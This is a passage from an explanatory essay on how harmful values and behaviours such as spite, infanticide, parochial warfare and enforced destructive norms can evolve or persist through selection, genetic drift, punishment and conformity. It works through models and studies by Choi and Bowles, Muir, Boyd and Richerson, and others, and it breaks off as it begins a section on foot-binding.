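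Andy Gardner and Stuart West developed the theory in the 2000s. They showed that N should count only the individuals that compete with one another, which may be far fewer than the whole population. Spite also evolves more easily if the attacker can pick out victims that lack its genes. Some bacteria burst and release a toxin that kills other strains but spares their clones, which carry a gene for immunity. In certain parasitic wasps, a single egg divides into many larvae inside a caterpillar, and some of these become sterile soldiers that kill less closely related larvae. Some biologists prefer to call these attacks altruism, because the attacker's relatives get the food or space that the victims would have used.

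People seldom compete in such small, closed groups. If the autumn raiders in the invented village brought home no grain and some of them died, selection within the village would ordinarily work against the wish to raid. Pure malice lowers a person's own chances of surviving and reproducing, so selection much more readily favours cruelty that brings in food or offspring.

### Killing another male's young

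Male lions and langur monkeys show how large the reward can be. When male lions take over a pride, they drive out the resident males and often kill the small cubs. Craig Packer and Anne Pusey, who studied lions in the Serengeti, attributed about a quarter of cub deaths in the first year to such killings. In the 1970s the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy described similar attacks by male langurs in India after they took over a troop.

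Killing cubs can benefit a male because a nursing mother usually doesn't conceive, and he may have only about two years before rivals remove him. Suppose he has 24 months, pregnancy lasts 4, and a mother with a young cub won't conceive for another 15. If he spares the cub, his own offspring will be 5 months old when he loses the pride, and the next males will probably kill it. If he kills the cub and the mother conceives after 5 months, his offspring will be 15 months old and much more likely to survive. So killing by some males makes killing more advantageous for others. A female who refuses to mate with the killer loses breeding time, and if she does mate with him, any sons they have may inherit his tendency to kill cubs.

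Some primatologists objected that crowding near people had made Hrdy's langurs abnormal. Carola Borries and colleagues later used DNA to test paternity among wild langurs in Nepal. The attackers had not fathered the infants they attacked, and they probably fathered the mothers' next infants, which strongly supports Hrdy's explanation. Older naturalists sometimes preferred not to describe such behaviour. Williams repeats a passage that Hrdy found in a treatise on Antarctic penguins. Its author mentions gangs of "hooligans" that kill stray chicks, but declines to describe their crimes.

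Lions have lasted for a very long time despite killing cubs. They also hunt together, and lionesses nurse one another's cubs. The killing reduces the number of cubs that a pride raises, but evidently not by enough to end the species. Selection can therefore sustain the behaviour that would come from valuing the death of cubs for its own sake, though this doesn't show that lions hold such a value.

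### Selection between groups

If harm makes a group less successful, competition between groups might reduce it; for example, a group of saints might beat a group of sociopaths. Biologists call this group selection.

The prisoner's dilemma above can illustrate this. Take two groups of 100 people, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20. In the first group, helpers average 11.4 points and refusers 12.4. In the second, they average 9.6 and 10.6. If everyone leaves offspring in proportion to their points, the helpers' share falls from 80 to 78.6 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 18.5 per cent in the second. But the first group produces more offspring, so the share of helpers across both groups rises slightly, from 50 to 50.2 per cent.

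This can't continue if the groups stay as they are, because helpers keep becoming rarer within each one. It also fails if people move between groups so much that all the groups become alike. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* lists the conditions that help group selection most: small groups of close relatives, few migrants, and the complete extinction of groups that fail. Most biologists have thought this combination too rare to explain much cooperation in nature. A breeder can impose it, though, and two experiments show how strong the effect can be.

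In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), Michael Wade bred separate populations of flour beetles, which eat one another's eggs and pupae. Every 37 days he counted the adults. In one treatment he founded new populations from the largest existing ones, and in another from the smallest. The populations diverged within three or four generations. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds the large line averaged 178 beetles and the small line 20. Beetles from the small line were also more cannibalistic. Eating a neighbour's eggs feeds the eater and shrinks the population, so in that line selection within groups and selection between groups both favoured cannibalism. Numbers also fell, from more than 200 to near 50, in populations where Wade applied no selection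 between groups. Competition among individuals may have caused much of that fall.

William Muir used the method to reduce harm. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and breeding from the best layers can make this worse. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens are also the nastiest, because they lay well partly by harming their cagemates. In the experiment reported in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), Muir housed the daughters of each cock together in shared cages and bred from a family only if the group as a whole did well. The annual death rate fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, close to the 9.1 per cent in an unselected line kept in single-bird cages, where no hen could peck another. The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

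The hens in each cage were at least half-sisters, so kin selection also contributed to this result. Muir didn't breed a line from the best individual layers under the same conditions, which would have been a more direct comparison. Still, deaths fell so much that selection on families must have changed how the hens behaved.

Wade's small populations and Muir's hens together show that group selection favours whatever traits make a group succeed by the standard in use, whether or not they are kind. In the line Wade selected for small population size, those traits included cannibalism. In nature, groups may succeed by destroying other groups.

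### Kind at home and hostile abroad

Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, tested this possibility by simulating 20 groups of early human foragers, each with 26 members of one generation. Each agent was either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists gave up 0.01 to provide a benefit of 0.02, shared equally by the whole group, so a contributor got back less than a tenth of what he gave up. Tolerant agents gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups. Parochial agents missed out on those gains and made hostility more likely. Only agents who were both parochial and altruistic fought, since the others would not risk their lives for the group.

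Hostile groups went to war more often when one had many more fighters than the other. If 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other were fighters, for example, a hostile meeting led to war 20 per cent of the time. The stronger group then won 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise the war was a draw. Fighters on both sides had a 14 per cent chance of dying. After a victory, the winners in this example also killed half of the losing group's survivors, and their own offspring took the empty places. A quarter of each new generation moved to another group at random.

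In Choi and Bowles's model, every agent began tolerant and selfish. Over many thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15 per cent of agents were altruists and about 15 per cent were parochial. In the warlike state, both figures were about 85 per cent, three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile, and 3.6 per cent of the population died in war each generation. Estimates of war deaths from archaeology and studies of foraging peoples are more than three times as high, so the result doesn't depend on an implausible amount of killing.

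Neither altruism nor parochialism could survive without the other. Without wars, altruists lost out to freeloaders in their own group, while parochial agents who weren't altruistic gave up trade but wouldn't fight. Even in the warlike state, a fighter, who was both parochial and altruistic, would usually have left more offspring by becoming tolerant or selfish. Fighters spread because they mostly won wars against groups with fewer fighters, and the land they took went to groups made up mostly of fighters.

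This result is awkward for the survival argument. As in the invented village, the agents who make sacrifices for their neighbours also kill outsiders, and the peaceful agents do little for anyone unless they profit by it. Choi and Bowles acknowledge that nobody has found genes for either trait and that teaching can redirect or override human hostility to outsiders. The model also leaves out the way groups can compete through learned customs. Larger groups and more migration both made fighters rarer, so the result may apply less well to modern societies than to small bands.

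### How long selection takes

Selection can take a long time to make a harmful trait common. Suppose people with a trait leave 1 per cent more offspring than people without it. The ratio of people with the trait to people without it then grows by 1 per cent each generation. For the trait to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, this ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes about 919 generations (ln 9,801 ÷ 0.01), or roughly 23,000 years at 25 years a generation. The trait takes about 240 of those generations to reach even 10 per cent.

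A stronger advantage shortens the wait almost in proportion, so a 10 per cent advantage takes about a tenth as long as a 1 per cent advantage. Most of the change in Muir's hens came within three generations because he rejected whole families at once. In Choi and Bowles's model, the shift from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, because winning groups replaced large parts of losing ones.

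People began farming about 10,000 years ago, or some 400 generations. If 1 per cent of people had a cruel disposition then, and it gave them a steady advantage of 1 per cent, about 35 per cent would have it now. If the advantage shrank as the disposition spread, as the hawks' does, the share would be smaller.

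## Can chance remove helping or spread a harmful value?

Those figures assume that the cruel disposition spreads exactly as its average advantage predicts. In a small population it may not, because some people have many children and others have none for reasons unrelated to their values.

Suppose ten people live on an island, and five of them want to help strangers. No strangers ever land, so the wish doesn't affect how many children anyone has. Every generation consists of ten people, each of whom inherits the wish, or the lack of it, from one random member of the generation before. The next generation will contain exactly five helpers only about 25 per cent of the time (252/1,024). If it contains seven, the generation after that starts from seven, and nothing pulls the number back to five. The number keeps changing at random until it reaches ten or zero, which takes about 14 generations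 on average. After that it can change only if a mutation or a newcomer brings the missing trait back.

This is genetic drift. Eventually all ten islanders will have inherited the trait from one member of the first generation, and each of the original ten is equally likely to be that person. So the chance that everyone ends up a helper is one in two if the first generation had five helpers, and one in ten if it had only one.

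### The odds of a takeover

The statistician Patrick Moran devised a model in 1958 that combines drift with selection. At each step one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population, so the size N stays the same. Suppose holders of a value have fitness r and everyone else has fitness 1.

1. The number of holders rises when a holder reproduces and a non-holder dies, and falls when the opposite happens. With i holders, these chances are in the ratio ri(N − i) to i(N − i), so a rise is always r times as likely as a fall.
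2. Write x(i) for the chance that i holders eventually take over. It follows from step 1 that the increase from x(i) to x(i + 1) is 1/r times the increase before it.
3. Since x(0) is 0 and x(N) is 1, all the increases add up to 1. So x(1) × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1.
4. Summing the series gives x(1) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

This is the fixation probability of a trait that starts with one individual. If r is 1, every term in the series is 1 and the probability is 1/N, as on the island. The table gives this probability for traits that change fitness by 1 per cent.

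| Population | 1% disadvantage | No difference | 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0058 | 0.01 | 0.0157 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.001 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | below 10^−45 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

Among 100 people, a trait that lowers fitness by 1 per cent takes over more than half as often as one that makes no difference, but among 10,000 it effectively never does. Even a wish to help that raised its holders' fitness by 1 per cent would disappear about 99 times in 100 if it began with one person in a large population (last column). This matters for the survival argument, since a population might lack the wish just because the few people who had it were unlucky.

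Chance usually dominates when the difference in fitness is well below 1/N. Among 100 people, a disadvantage of 0.1 per cent lowers the fixation probability only from 0.01 to 0.0095. N is the effective population size, which is usually smaller than the head count because some people have no children and others have many. *Mutability of demographic noise in microbial range expansions* calls this limit on selection by its usual name, the drift barrier.

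Drift is also slow. Under the island's rules, a neutral trait that starts with one person and eventually spreads to everyone takes about twice as many generations as there are people. In the village of 200, that is 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. The village would have to stay isolated throughout, since even one or two migrants per generation tend to keep neighbouring populations alike. So drift could plausibly spread a cruelty that slightly lowers fitness through a small, isolated band, but it is a poor explanation for one that a whole species shares.

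### How drift lets exploiters in

A neutral change can alter which strategies selection favours next. In a village where everyone plays tit-for-tat, someone who helps unconditionally does as well as the rest, because everyone helps and no one has reason to retaliate. The share of unconditional helpers can therefore drift. Suppose again that help gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the giver, and that each pair plays four rounds on average.

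1. While exploiters are rare, reciprocators and unconditional helpers both earn 2 per round, or 8 in all.
2. An exploiter earns 3 from a reciprocator, who helps only once, and 12 from an unconditional helper.
3. If a share y of the village helps unconditionally, an exploiter averages 3 + 9y. This is more than 8 when y is above 5/9.

Exploiters do worse than their neighbours until unconditional helpers reach about 56 per cent. Above that share, exploiters spread, and they can take over the whole population if few enough reciprocators are left.

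Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. In *In and out of equilibrium I*, García and van Veelen (2016) proved that for every equilibrium of such a game, some neutral newcomer can drift in and give a second newcomer an advantage, if the pairs are likely enough to keep playing. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) simulated strategies as programs of any length, so that mutation could in principle reach any of them. Populations of 512 and 1,024 kept moving between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of these moves in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

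Drift can also end a period of exploitation. Among people who never help, a man who refuses at first and then copies his partner does as well as anyone, because his partners never help and so he never does either. If such men become common by drift, a newcomer who helps twice before he starts copying can get each of them to cooperate. He loses 1 in the first round and gains 2 in each later one, for a total of 5 over four rounds, while they get nothing from one another.

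The middle step, in which unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat, does not always need chance. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied a finite population with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat. The population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, and under some conditions it spent almost all its time at tit-for-tat. But as García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, the model slightly reduced tit-for-tat's payoff to account for its complexity, so unconditional cooperators replaced it by selection, not drift. Mistakes can also give unconditional cooperators an advantage, according to *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, because one accidental defection may lead two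 tit-for-tat players to retaliate against each other for a long time, while unconditional cooperators don't retaliate.

García and Traulsen also object to the choice of strategies. Two of the three cooperate, so if selection were very weak, a population drifting among them at random would cooperate about two-thirds of the time. When García and Traulsen included every strategy that responds to a partner's last move, the population cooperated somewhat less. The exact share of time that these simulated populations spend cooperating is therefore a poor predictor of how much real societies cooperate.

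All these models also keep the population's size fixed, so a village of exploiters stays as large as a village of helpers. The models can therefore show how helping disappears, but not whether a population would survive without it.

### The one-third law

Chance can also make a rare strategy common enough that selection stops opposing it. In the four-round game, reciprocators do worse than exploiters until they make up a sixth of the population, and better after that. Starting from a single reciprocator, the strategy could reach that share by chance in a finite population, but not in an infinite one. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) worked out which conditions favour this in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*.

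Suppose newcomers get a payoff of *a* against one another and *b* against residents, while residents get *c* against newcomers and *d* against one another. If each strategy is the best reply to itself (*a* > *c* and *d* > *b*), newcomers have the advantage once their share of the population exceeds (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*). Under the one-third law, if this threshold is below one third, a single newcomer takes over with a probability above 1/*N*, the probability for a neutral newcomer in a population of size *N*. The law holds when the population is large enough and the game has only a small effect on fitness.

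The condition is the same as a + 2b > c + 2d, which compares the two strategies' payoffs when a third of their opponents are newcomers. The share is a third because an invasion has to pass through every stage from rare to common, and newcomers make up a third of opponents on average over its whole course.

The law applies whether or not the newcomer is kind. In the payoff table for the raids, a raider with no partner got 1, the same as a stay-at-home. Suppose instead that he hurts himself on the pass and gets 0.6. Raiding then does better than staying at home only once raiders exceed 0.4/1.4, or about 29 per cent of the village. That is below a third, so a lone raider has a better chance of converting the village than a man with a harmless new habit. If the lone raider gets only 0.4, the threshold rises to 37.5 per cent and his chance is worse than that man's. Even when the raider's chance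 is better, it may be only slightly above 1 in 200.

A population can be too small or too large for chance to favour a lone reciprocator. With the four-round payoffs, it must have more than six members. In a smaller group, any benefit he gives goes to a large share of his competitors, which is also why spite benefits an individual more easily among five castaways than in a village. In a very large population, selection against a rare reciprocator is too strong for luck to overcome.

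### When chance favours helpers

Helping has another possible advantage when population size can vary. *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (Constable, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) models producers, which release a substance that helps everything nearby to reproduce, and non-producers, which use the substance without making any. A population made up only of producers is larger than one made up only of non-producers.

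Suppose that a place can support 150 producers or 100 non-producers, and that producing does not reduce an individual's reproduction. A single producer then takes over a settled population of non-producers with probability 1/100, while a single non-producer takes over a settled population of producers with probability 1/150. Both are the neutral probability of 1/N, where N is the size of the settled population, so the larger population is harder to take over.

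Producers can keep this advantage even if production lowers their basic birth rate by a fraction ε. If the place supports N₁ producers or N₂ non-producers, the condition in the paper simplifies to ε < ln(N₁/N₂)/N₂. When N₁ is 150 and N₂ is 100, producers can lose up to about 0.4 per cent of their birth rate. When N₁ is 15,000 and N₂ is 10,000, the limit is only about 0.004 per cent. If the population lives in many small patches with little movement between them, the limit on ε doubles and depends on the size of each patch, not the number of patches.

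Constable and colleagues compare their model with an experiment on yeast. Ordinary yeast makes an enzyme that breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so neighbouring cells can use the sugar too. A mutant that didn't make the enzyme started as 1 per cent of the yeast on a plate, and after about 800 generations the experimenters could no longer detect it. This fits the model but isn't strong evidence for the effect of chance, because yeast cells on a plate sit next to their own offspring, which would favour producers anyway.

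The result depends on the starting conditions. If equal numbers of producers and non-producers share a well-mixed place from the beginning, whichever has the higher birth rate is more likely to win. In *Social evolution under demographic stochasticity*, McLeod and Day (2019) report that random births and deaths always favour altruism over spite when the act changes how likely others are to die, but can favour either one when it changes how many offspring others have.

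In Constable and colleagues' more general model, any trait that makes its population larger has an advantage, and helping is only one such trait. If the raiders in the invented village shared their stolen grain with everybody, the village would grow and become harder for a peaceful newcomer to convert.

### How long would an unneeded instinct last?

Suppose a wish to help no longer affects survival. Mutations will still damage the genes behind it, but selection will no longer remove the damaged copies. If mutation disables 1 in 100,000 working copies each generation, the share still working after t generations is (1 − 0.00001)^t. That share falls to one half after ln 2/0.00001 generations, or about 69,000, which is about 1.7 million years for humans.

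This figure is for a single gene. An instinct probably depends on many genes. If damage to any one of a hundred would abolish it, half the population would lack it after about 690 generations, or 17,000 years. Selection can remove an unused trait just as fast. With the same mutation rate, a single gene that lowers its carriers' fitness by 1 per cent also falls to a frequency of half after about 690 generations.

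The Mexican tetra, a fish with sighted populations in rivers and blind ones in caves, shows the effects of both selection and chance. In 2007 Meredith Protas and colleagues crossed the two kinds and mapped the genome regions that affect eye size. In every region, the cave version made the eyes or lenses smaller. If the eyes had decayed by chance alone, some cave versions should have made them larger. For pigment cells, the cave versions had effects in both directions, as expected under drift. Eye tissue uses a lot of energy, which may be why selection removed it, though some of the same genes could also have had useful effects elsewhere in the body.

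David Lahti and colleagues reviewed many cases of this kind in *Relaxed selection in the wild* (2009). Traits that have lost their use decline at very different rates, and one of the main reasons is that some reduce survival or reproduction more than others. Behaviour can last a long time. Richard Coss, a co-author, found that some ground squirrels still treat snakes as dangerous even though their ancestors had lived without snakes for tens of thousands of years or more.

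An instinct that nothing triggers does its carriers little harm, as with the fear of snakes where there are no snakes. A wish to help strangers would also do little harm on an island that strangers never reach. Where strangers do come and take food without returning it, people lose food each time they act on the wish, and it should disappear much sooner. Likewise, if the raiders moved to an empty island, their pleasure in other people's suffering could survive for thousands of generations, because it would do nobody there any harm.

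### Values that people copy

Drift also affects learned traits. In *Random drift and culture change* (2004), Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan showed that a model in which people copy one another at random reproduces the pattern of common and rare baby names in the United States. A neutral trait has the same odds of taking over whether it is copied or inherited, but copying can be much faster. If each of the 200 villagers copied a random neighbour once a year, a neutral value that took over would take about 400 years to do so, instead of 10,000. If they all copied the same few preachers, it would take even less time, because the effective population would be much smaller. However, names have few consequences, and people are probably choosier about whose values they adopt.

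Hanson has argued that whole cultures now drift. He uses the word more loosely than geneticists do, for changes in a culture that selection fails to correct. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay in reply, quotes his main premise that cultural evolution stays adaptive only if variety and selection are strong enough to outweigh internal drift and changes in the environment. Hanson thinks that variety and selection have weakened while drift and environmental change have increased. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and their elites increasingly share one culture. War, famine and disease now seldom destroy a culture. Meanwhile, the economy changes quickly, and people admire activists who change customs for reasons unrelated to survival.

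According to the summary of his 2024 talk in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, Hanson believes that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. The 1/N rule gives his argument some support. If cultures compete as wholes, N is the number of cultures. Selection among 100,000 cultures would reliably remove one with a 1 per cent disadvantage, but among 100, that culture would have more than half the chance of taking over that it would have with no disadvantage.

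In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson warns that "maladaptive lineages go away", so people who want their values to last need them to be adaptive. He expects faster-growing groups to replace the present culture, then become rich and peaceful and drift too. Curing this drift would take drastic changes to restore selection among cultures.

A commenter on another of Hanson's essays, *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, replies that most people in 1500 would have been horrified by women voting and owning land, and would have called these changes maladaptive too. Hanson uses "maladaptive" to mean leaving fewer descendants, so this doesn't refute him. But it is a good reason not to assume that values get worse when selection weakens. Selection among cultures often rewarded conquest, and a culture under less pressure can drop a cruel custom as well as a useful one.

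Random copying within separate countries also wouldn't explain why many of the changes Hanson describes, such as the shift towards smaller families, go in the same direction in one country after another. The countries may copy one another, or the new values may spread because individuals like them. The second case would be selection among ideas working against reproduction, and calling it drift would hide the cause.

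### After a takeover

A value that has spread by chance can also disappear by chance. Suppose everyone holds a neutral value, and each person has a probability u per generation of switching to a new, equally neutral alternative. A population of N people then produces an average of Nu alternatives per generation, and each takes over with probability 1/N. The established value is therefore replaced at an average rate of u per generation, whatever the size of the population. If u is 1 in 100,000, the value lasts about 100,000 generations on average. It lasts this long only because alternatives are rare, and nothing restores it if one of them starts to spread. Learned values probably change much sooner, since people think of alternatives far more often than genes mutate.

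Chance can therefore spread a harmful value without making it stable. It becomes stable only if something then works against the alternatives. In the version of the raids where a man without a partner gets 0.6, chance only has to raise the raiders' share of the population past the barrier, and selection then keeps them common.

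## How can punishment and custom keep a harmful norm in place?

Raiding can also stay common if the villagers fine or beat anyone who refuses to go, even when the raiders bring home no grain and some of them die. Raiding is then a norm, a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and often punish one another for breaking.

The Turkana of northern Kenya raid neighbouring peoples for cattle in parties of several hundred men, most of whom are neither relatives nor daily companions. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that these parties hold together partly because the community beats or fines cowards and deserters.

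### Nineteen small fines

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, built the standard model of how punishment supports a norm. It works like this:

1. Groups form at random from a large population, and each group interacts over many rounds.
2. In every round, each member either complies with the norm, at some cost to himself, or refuses.
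3. Members see who refused and can punish them. Punishing someone costs the punisher something too.
4. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

If complying with a norm costs each member of a group of 20 3 units, and each of the other 19 members fines a refuser 1 unit, a member loses 3 units by complying and 19 by refusing. Complying would still be the better choice if only four of the others were willing to fine him, since he would lose 4 units by refusing.

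Suppose next that each act of compliance changes the group's total welfare by B, spread equally over the 20 members, so the man who complies gets B/20. He is better off complying if B/20 − 3 > −19, or B > −320. Within that limit, he will follow the norm whether it is useful, pointless or very destructive. This is what "anything else" means in Boyd and Richerson's title.

Suppose each raider provokes reprisals that take 2 points from every member of the group. If all 20 men go, each loses 40 to reprisals and 3 by going, or 43 in all. A man who stayed home while the other 19 went would lose 38 to reprisals and 19 in fines, or 57 in all, so each man goes. Everyone would be 43 points better off if nobody went.

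A group without the norm is also stable. A lone enforcer there loses 3 by complying and loses more by fining the other 19 people, and a fine of 1 is too small to make any of them comply. The model therefore can't predict which norms a group will have. Chance could push the number of enforcers past the threshold, or a custom that was once useful could persist after it stops being useful.

### Who punishes the people who don't punish?

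Punishment helps maintain the norm, but people can leave the punishing to others. Suppose that a man loses 0.2 points each time he fines someone, and that people who mean to comply fail by mistake 1 time in 100. A man who complies but never fines anyone saves 19 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.038 points a round. Nothing offsets this small saving, so men like him slowly become more common. Once no more than two of a man's neighbours would fine him, he loses fewer points by refusing than by complying, and the norm collapses.

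Boyd and Richerson argued that a harmful norm can persist through second-order punishment, in which people also punish those who fail to punish norm-breakers. In their model, "moralistic" members punish anyone who refuses to follow the norm, anyone who fails to punish a refuser, and anyone who fails to punish those people in turn. A member who saves 0.2 by not punishing a refuser can then lose up to 19 by being punished.

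Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, doubt that anyone really keeps track of failures to punish failures to punish, and they compare the endless series to a mathematical trick. They replace it with conformist learning, a tendency to copy whatever most people do. They mean by this that people treat a practice's popularity as evidence of its worth, which is different from going along with the crowd to avoid looking odd. People in the model also copy whoever has done well. If p is the share of people who carry out some duty, such as fining refusers, p changes in each round by

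p(1 − p)[(1 − α)βΔ + α(2p − 1)].

Here Δ is the difference in payoff between those who do the duty and those who don't, β scales that difference to lie between −1 and 1, and α is the weight given to conformity. The last term is positive whenever most people do the duty.

Without punishment, α must exceed one half to keep people complying with a costly norm. Henrich and Boyd think this is unrealistic, because a society that conformist would never adopt anything new. Much weaker conformity can keep punishment common, because people rarely have to punish once nearly everyone complies. The α required is about the error rate times the cost of fining, divided by the size of the fine. With the numbers above, that is 0.01 × 0.2/1, or 0.002. Each further level of punishment multiplies this requirement by the error rate times the group size, which is 0.2 here, so second-order punishment requires an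 α of only 0.0004. If mistakes are rare enough, any conformity, however weak, will stabilise punishment at some level. People at the level below then have a reason to punish, and so on down to the original norm.

Conformity can also make up for weak fines. If each fine were only 0.1, a refuser would lose about 2 and a complier 3, so self-interest would favour refusing. By Henrich and Boyd's formula, compliance would still be stable if conformity had about a quarter of the total weight. They suggest this is one reason people pay more tax, queue more and vote more than the likely penalties would explain.

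Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) observe in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that the burden of complying stays the same however many others comply, while the burden of punishing shrinks as refusers become rarer. In the example, an enforcer loses 2 when he has ten refusers to fine, but only 0.2 when he has one. Selection within the group therefore works only weakly against punishers once the norm is common, and even modest competition between groups can preserve them. Punishers might also wait until enough others are ready to join in, as in a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, described in Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*.

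An established norm may influence genetic evolution. Henrich and Boyd calculate that a gene which makes people less likely to break an enforced norm by mistake will usually spread, because its carriers are punished less often. They had helpful norms in mind, but their condition for the gene to spread does not depend on the norm's benefit to the group. In a village that had fined men for missing the raids over many generations, selection could therefore favour boys who took to raiding easily, and some of them might come to want it for its own sake.

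### Punishing for profit

Krasnow and colleagues think this line of research began with a mistake. In real life, people who are punished often start to contribute, and the punisher shares the benefit. Boyd and Richerson had also modelled this possibility and found that if punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, then punishers, cooperators who never punish, and free riders can all persist together. Krasnow and colleagues suspect that Boyd and Richerson didn't trust this result and so turned to moralists who punish non-punishers, which Krasnow and colleagues call a questionable assumption about people.

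In one set of simulations, agents punish free riders some of the time, with a probability that evolves. An agent who has been punished later cooperates whenever the same punisher is present. Groups break up and re-form, so a punisher keeps meeting free riders who don't know him. Cooperation and punishment then evolve by selection among individuals, even in fairly large groups.

If people punish mainly for profit, the range of stable norms is much narrower than the range of possible norms. A villager would gain by forcing his neighbours to go on raids that bring back grain for the whole village, but not on raids that bring nothing home. This limit therefore does little to protect the people they raid.

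The philosopher Nathan Cofnas argues in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020) that norms spread more through deliberate imposition than through copying, as majority coalitions in early human bands imposed them for the common good. He thinks people with enough power can impose almost any norm, but that norms which frustrate many people's evolved impulses are less stable because they provoke resistance. On this view, we would expect harmful norms to fall mostly on people outside the ruling coalition, such as foreigners, slaves and often women.

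### What people punish in experiments

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would enforce a norm that harmed their own group. Players in groups of four could keep their money or put it into a common pot. Each member got back 0.2 for every unit in the pot, so the group lost a fifth of everything it contributed. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round in groups without fines and 3.4 in groups whose members could fine one another. After paying for the fines, players in the groups with fines earned 10.8 units less over the whole experiment than players in the groups without them.

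The researchers shuffled the players' labels every round, so revenge explains little of this. They also showed the rules to new participants and paid them for guessing the most common opinion. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for everyone. Some participants also saw a record of earlier play, and those who saw more punishment more strongly condemned giving nothing. Onlookers seem to take punishment as evidence that the behaviour is wrong, so it may do more than deter people.

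The players probably brought the norm with them from ordinary life, where contributing usually helps. The experiment therefore shows that punishment can maintain a usually good rule in a setting where it does not help, at a small cost and for 20 rounds. It does not show that punishment can keep a cruel norm in place for long.

People also punish generosity. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran a similar game with students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. This time contributions helped the group, because each token in the pot returned 0.4 to each of the four members, or 1.6 in all. A player could also pay 1 token to take 3 away from another. In every city players punished those who gave less than they did. In some cities, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, they also often punished those who gave at least as much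 as they did.

Where players punished generous contributors, the chance to punish raised cooperation much less. With punishment available, players gave about 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. Punishment of generous players was more common in countries where survey respondents were readier to excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Some of it was probably revenge by stingy players who guessed who had fined them. Students in an anonymous game can't represent a country's customs, but the results are evidence against the idea that people who punish naturally favor helping. This behavior could not have appeared in Krasnow and colleagues' simulation, because agents there could not punish cooperators.

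### Enforcing a norm one dislikes

*Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review, describes following an enforced norm as a matter of self-interest. A villager who pities the people in the next valley will therefore join a raid on them if he expects 19 fines for refusing. He may also fine others who refuse, because his neighbours might suspect that he is unwilling if he only joins in.

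*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy, 2005) models how people can come to enforce a norm they privately oppose. A few agents sincerely support the norm and always enforce it. The rest privately oppose it, but their convictions are weaker, and they comply if enough of their neighbours press them. Under enough pressure, they also begin to press others. When every agent could observe the whole population, the believers were too small a share of it to change anyone's behaviour. When agents saw only their neighbours, a small cluster of believers could turn the people around it into enforcers, who then converted the next ring, until almost everyone was enforcing a norm that almost everyone disliked. A few ties between distant parts of the population could stop the spread, because they let agents see people who weren't complying.

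Suppose that ten of the 200 villagers love the raids and the other 190 would happily stop. If the ten are scattered, their neighbours dismiss each of them as a crank. If the ten live on one lane, a man at the end of it who would happily stop sees only enthusiasm around him, so he goes along and presses others to do the same. The pressure spreads this way until, on the far side of the village, it comes from people who would also happily stop.

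Willer, Macy and Ko Kuwabara looked for this false enforcement in the laboratory in 2009. They led participants to go along with a group's baseless judgement that one sample of wine was better than another. Participants who went along criticised a lone dissenter when others could see their ratings, but were kinder to him in private.

A real custom can also persist because people misjudge what their neighbours think. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed young married men in Riyadh. Most approved of women working outside the home, but most also underestimated how many other men approved. When the researchers told men the true figure, they were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and several months later their wives were more likely to have applied for work outside the home.

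A norm like this is not a harmful value by the definition used here, because hardly anyone wants the outcome for its own sake. It can kill just as many people while it lasts, but it should be easier to end than a norm people believe in, since accurate information about what others think may be enough.

### Foot-binding as a marriage convention

A custom can also persist without punishment if each person is better off doing what the others do. Economists call this a convention, and driving on one side of the road is the usual example. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argues that Chinese foot-binding was a convention about whom people could marry.

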